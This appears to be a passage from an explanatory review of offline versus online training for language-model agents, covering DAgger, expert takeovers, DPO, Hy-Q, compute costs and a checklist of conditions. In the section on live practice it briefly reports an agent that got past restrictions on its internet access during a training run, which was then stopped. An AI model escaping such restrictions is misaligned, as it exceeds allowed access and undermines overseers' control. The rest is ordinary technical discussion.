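Failed attempts helped far more than extra expert runs, probably because they showed the agent what happens after a wrong move. The agent can learn this from a recorded mistake only if the data identify it as a mistake, so noisy data need rewards or preference labels. This is a good reason to use preference data instead of plain imitation, and also a reason to keep some bad runs in the dataset.

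Tuning mattered nearly as much as the choice of algorithm. Before tuning, CQL did worse than imitation on two of the three tasks with expert data. The researchers tuned it without further trials in the environment, which matters when trials are expensive. Even after tuning, CQL never reached the goal in a large maze, whereas imitation with expert data reached it in about 5% of runs.

Offline reinforcement learning also has an advantage when only a few decisions matter. The paper calls a state critical if only a few actions there lead to a good result. A robot can approach an object in many ways, but it has to grip the object correctly. In the cooking game, a player can take a detour through the garden, but one wrong cut can make the game unwinnable. Offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to identify which decisions require precision, while an imitator is trained to copy them all equally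 closely.

### Mistakes that lead outside the data

An agent trained on an expert's runs learns what to do in the situations the expert encountered. A mistake can put it in a situation that its data don't contain, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose such an agent makes a mistake in 1% of familiar situations and gets every action wrong after its first mistake. On average, it gets 2 actions wrong in a 20-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. An agent that recovered immediately from each mistake would average 0.2 and 1.

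*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the worst case, the number of errors grows with the square of the task's length. The growth is only linear if the agent also learns what an expert would do in the situations the agent itself reaches.

The quadratic growth of error with run length matters less when an agent earns a reward only for finishing. Further mistakes can't make a failed run any worse, so the result depends on whether the agent makes at least one fatal mistake. If the chance of a fatal mistake is 1% per step, the chance of failure is 18% over 20 steps and 63% over 100. If every mistake is fatal, recovery training is useless and the agent should learn to avoid the first mistake, for which expert data may be enough. Recovery training helps when a run can still be saved but the agent hasn't learned how to save it.

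Language-model agents often make such mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to look for errors in runs by Qwen3-8B and found at least one in 79% of runs on BFCL-v3, a test of tool use over several turns, and in 96% on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The agent had limited ability to correct its errors. Many of these runs could probably have been saved. In *PivotOPD*, Konuk, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2026) traced failures to an early wrong action and found that a few turns of guidance after it were often enough to restore success.

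DAgger (dataset aggregation), an older method from robotics, addresses this problem. In Li and colleagues' version for language models, a random draw decides whether the student or a stronger teacher acts at each turn, and the teacher's share of turns shrinks as training goes on. At every turn, the teacher also states what it would do, and the student learns to imitate that answer. The student therefore learns how to continue after its own mistakes, while the teacher's turns keep the early runs from failing completely.

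The DAgger agents were 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained to fix software bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 tasks, they solved 27.3% and 29.8%. The strongest alternative, on-policy distillation, solved 23.4% and 26.2%. In that method, the student acts alone and the teacher corrects its word probabilities. SFT and GRPO did worse still. The comparison with GRPO isn't quite fair, because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, chosen to be moderately difficult, while the DAgger agents had 2,338 tasks and a teacher.

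SFT and DAgger imitated the same teacher, so the main difference between them was whether the student trained on situations its own actions had led to. The comparison is evidence against the premise that a fixed set of expert runs is enough, but it doesn't support reward maximisation, because DAgger's training loss contains no reward.

A fixed dataset can also include examples of recovering from mistakes. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student start each bug fix and hand over to an expert at a random turn, usually within the first 30. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs that passed all the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. The method is offline because the runs were complete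 before this training began, although the data suit one particular student.

This raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with imitating complete expert runs. The larger model solved 40.0% of the tasks. An earlier model trained only on expert runs solved 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%, so differences in testing can shift a score by as much as the gain.

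Lauffer and colleagues also found that training a student on its own successful runs could make it much worse. Many of these runs eventually passed the tests but contained long loops, such as repeatedly reading the same file in pieces. BPO, the method that did best on ScienceWorld, relied on the model's own successful runs. Filtering runs by success may be enough for short household and science tasks but not for software tasks of up to 80 turns.

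An online learner can concentrate on recovery too. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistakes that a command-line agent repeated across many tasks, then started new online attempts at the steps where those mistakes occurred. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed the tests and avoided the mistake. Eight kinds of mistake accounted for 52% of the agent's wrong steps, and after training the agent repeated the kinds that were measured 43% to 57% less often in new situations. This method requires an environment that can return to the middle of a task, but it needs no expert.

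### What live practice and recorded data cost

Online training takes a lot of computing even when the environment is only a program that checks answers. *Olmo 3* reports that generating answers took about five times as much computing as updating the weights for the 32-billion-parameter model, and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one. In a typical run, each training step lasted 1,000 seconds, and the updates took 125 of them. Engineers can cut part of this time by improving the software. An early version of the 7-billion-parameter run took about 15 days, and a repeat with better software took six.

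Live practice can also do harm, and not only with robots. An agent with access to real accounts can delete files or send messages. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access. An agent trained offline can't cause such accidents while it trains, but this only helps if collecting the data didn't require equally risky attempts. A person or a tested program can often collect expert runs safely. Runs that show an untrained agent's failures are harder to collect safely, because the agent usually has to fail to produce them.

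OffSeeker's figures leave out the cost of the recorded data. A fair comparison would count the cost of expert runs, discarded runs, labels and failed attempts towards offline training. It would also count live tests used to choose the settings, unless the settings can be tuned on the recorded data alone, as CQL's were.

An expensive dataset can still be worthwhile if it is reused to train several agents. Suppose the dataset costs \$9,000 to collect, each agent costs \$1,000 to train on it, and training an agent online costs \$4,000. Training one agent offline then costs \$10,000, two and a half times the online cost. The costs are equal for three agents, and offline training is cheaper for four or more. The saving is smaller if each agent needs its own set of mistakes, as in the methods that use the agent's failures as the rejected examples.

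### Offline training first, online training afterwards

The choice is often about the order in which to use the two methods. *Olmo 3* tested whether DPO on its pairs of strong and weak answers helps a model that will later train on rewards from checkers and a judge model. The average covers ten benchmarks:

| Training | Average | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
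| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then online reward | 71.9 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then online reward | 74.1 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On average, DPO added slightly more than online reward, and using both worked best. DPO helped most with programming but made the model slightly worse at following instructions, which online reward greatly improved. These are single runs of 1,000 steps, so the 0.8-point gap between DPO and online reward means little. The tests also mostly involve single answers rather than long tasks with many actions.

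After DPO, the model was also more likely to solve a hard maths problem at least once in several attempts. This gives GRPO more groups of attempts that contain a success to learn from, so offline training can help online training start even when it has little effect on the average score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an earlier model in the series that was trained in the same order: SFT, then DPO, then online reward training. Some of the preference data came from the model's own answers.

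DPO in turn depends on the SFT before it. *From SFT to RL* (2026) applied DPO to models after one and after five passes of SFT, and tested them on finding security flaws in code. Using five passes instead of one raised the final score by a relative 34.9% with DPO, and by 14.5% with ORPO, a method that combines imitation and preferences in one loss. ORPO did better than DPO after one pass, but DPO did better after enough SFT. These results are consistent with the failure of DPO alone in the Stanford experiment and of Agentic-DPO without its first round of SFT.

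Offline preferences can also guide later exploration without determining the final policy. Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses old comparisons to form a first estimate of the reward, weighting each judge's labels by an estimate of that judge's competence. The agent then keeps collecting comparisons online. In his experiments, the best results required online data when the reference policy was far from optimal, while DPO and IPO had only the original comparisons. The same dependence on coverage appears in Xie and colleagues' theory.

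### Keeping the recorded data in use

An agent that switches completely to online training may forget what it learned offline. Hy-Q, the method in *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), therefore includes recorded data in every update. It learns to predict the total reward that follows each action. It acts using its current policy, adds the resulting steps to its data, and trains on a mixture in which recorded steps always make up a large share.

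Suppose a player in a hallway can go left into a room where every command wins, or right into a room where only one of two commands wins. The recorded data contain only the left room. Both doors can lead to a win, so a learner that isn't cautious may rate them equally, go right, and then have to guess which command wins. A few attempts in online play would correct this. A pessimistic offline learner could avoid the right-hand room, but in large problems such caution is hard to compute or requires strong assumptions.

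Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on a simulated combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions at each. One wrong action rules out the full reward, so random play succeeds with probability $10^{-100}$. With 500,000 recorded steps and at most 25 million live steps, Hy-Q solved the lock using a fifth to a tenth as many steps in total as a specialised online method. Imitation failed on both datasets because they contained random actions. CQL solved the lock with data that mostly followed the correct sequence, but failed when the recorded actions were random.

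They then turned to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very rare. The datasets mixed steps from an expert agent with steps from a random player:

| Share of expert steps | Imitation | CQL | Hy-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Did reasonably well | Failed | Did well |
| 80% | Did reasonably well | Failed | Did well |
| 50% | Failed | Failed | Did well |

Hy-Q had 100,000 recorded steps, a tenth as many as imitation and CQL. It also needed less than a tenth as many live steps as RND, an online method that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. But the expert that supplied the recordings was trained with RND, so Hy-Q saves live steps only when the recordings are available without first training the expert.

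This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues' proof that combining offline data with exploration can't improve on the better of the two. The proof concerns the worst case in small problems, and compares a hybrid with online algorithms that explore systematically. Large problems often have no efficient algorithm of that kind, and recorded data can be used instead. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) notes that several experiments had found hybrid training better than either method alone, while the theory lagged behind.

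### Partial coverage and occasional refreshes

Even in small problems, combining the two can help if the demonstrator is good for only part of the task. Suppose a cook reliably finds the ingredients but has never used the stove. Xie and colleagues let the demonstrator play the first $h_*$ steps and have the learner explore from there. Once the learner can finish the task, it works out the early steps offline from the demonstrator's runs. For small $\varepsilon$, this takes about

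$$\frac{S}{\varepsilon^2}\left(H^2 h_* C + (H-h_*)^3 A\, C^2\right)$$

episodes, where $C$ is the concentrability coefficient for the early steps. With 20 steps, ten actions and $C = 2$, the result depends heavily on how much the demonstrator covers:

| Steps covered by the demonstrator | Episodes compared with purely online training |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 18% |
| 10 of 20 | 60% |
| 5 of 20 | 174% |

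The demonstrator helps most when only a few steps remain to explore. Purely offline training would be a poor choice even with 18 steps covered, because if the demonstrator acted at random for the last two, $C^*$ could rise to 200, and offline training would need about 20 times as many episodes as online training.

If the data are good but go out of date as the agent improves, refreshing them occasionally may be enough, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments. At their interval of 100 updates, a run of 1,000 updates would need only ten rounds of data collection. For a robot or an agent on a live website, ten supervised sessions are much easier to arrange than continuous access, and someone can check each batch before training resumes. The right interval depends on the task, since 100 updates was too long for chat.

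### Conditions and ways to check them

Several conditions can apply to the same task. An agent may need demonstrations to win its first game, for example, and online practice to recover from its mistakes. A small trial can often show which problem comes first, before anyone pays for a full training run. The sample sizes below are suggestions, and rare successes need larger ones:

| Condition | What it favours | A cheap way to check |
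|---|---|---|
| The data often contain what a good policy would do | Offline training | Measure the demonstrator's success rate. If it is below one divided by the number of actions, $C^*$ is larger than the number of actions |
| The data contain mistakes as well as successes | Offline reinforcement learning or preference pairs, rather than plain imitation | Check whether rewards or reliable labels identify the mistakes |
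| The starting model almost never wins | Demonstrations or easier tasks first, then preferences or online reward | Let it attempt 50 tasks 16 times each and count the wins |
| The starting model sometimes wins, and attempts are cheap and safe | Online reward | In the same trial, count the tasks with both wins and losses |
| Mistakes are reversible, but the data contain only perfect runs | Expert takeovers, DAgger or online practice | Let an expert take over 50 runs after the first mistake and count how many it saves |
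| The first mistake usually ends the task | Offline training on expert runs, with preference pairs for the critical decisions | Use the same takeovers. The expert will save few runs |
| Live attempts are dangerous or expensive | Offline training, or a few supervised refreshes | Price 100 attempts, estimate how many training needs, and compare this with the full cost of the data per agent |
| The demonstrator is good for only part of the task | Offline training for that part and exploration for the rest | Find the step at which most recorded runs go wrong |
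| More imitation no longer improves the model | DPO, with clearly worse responses as losers | Briefly compare more SFT on the winners with DPO on the same pairs |
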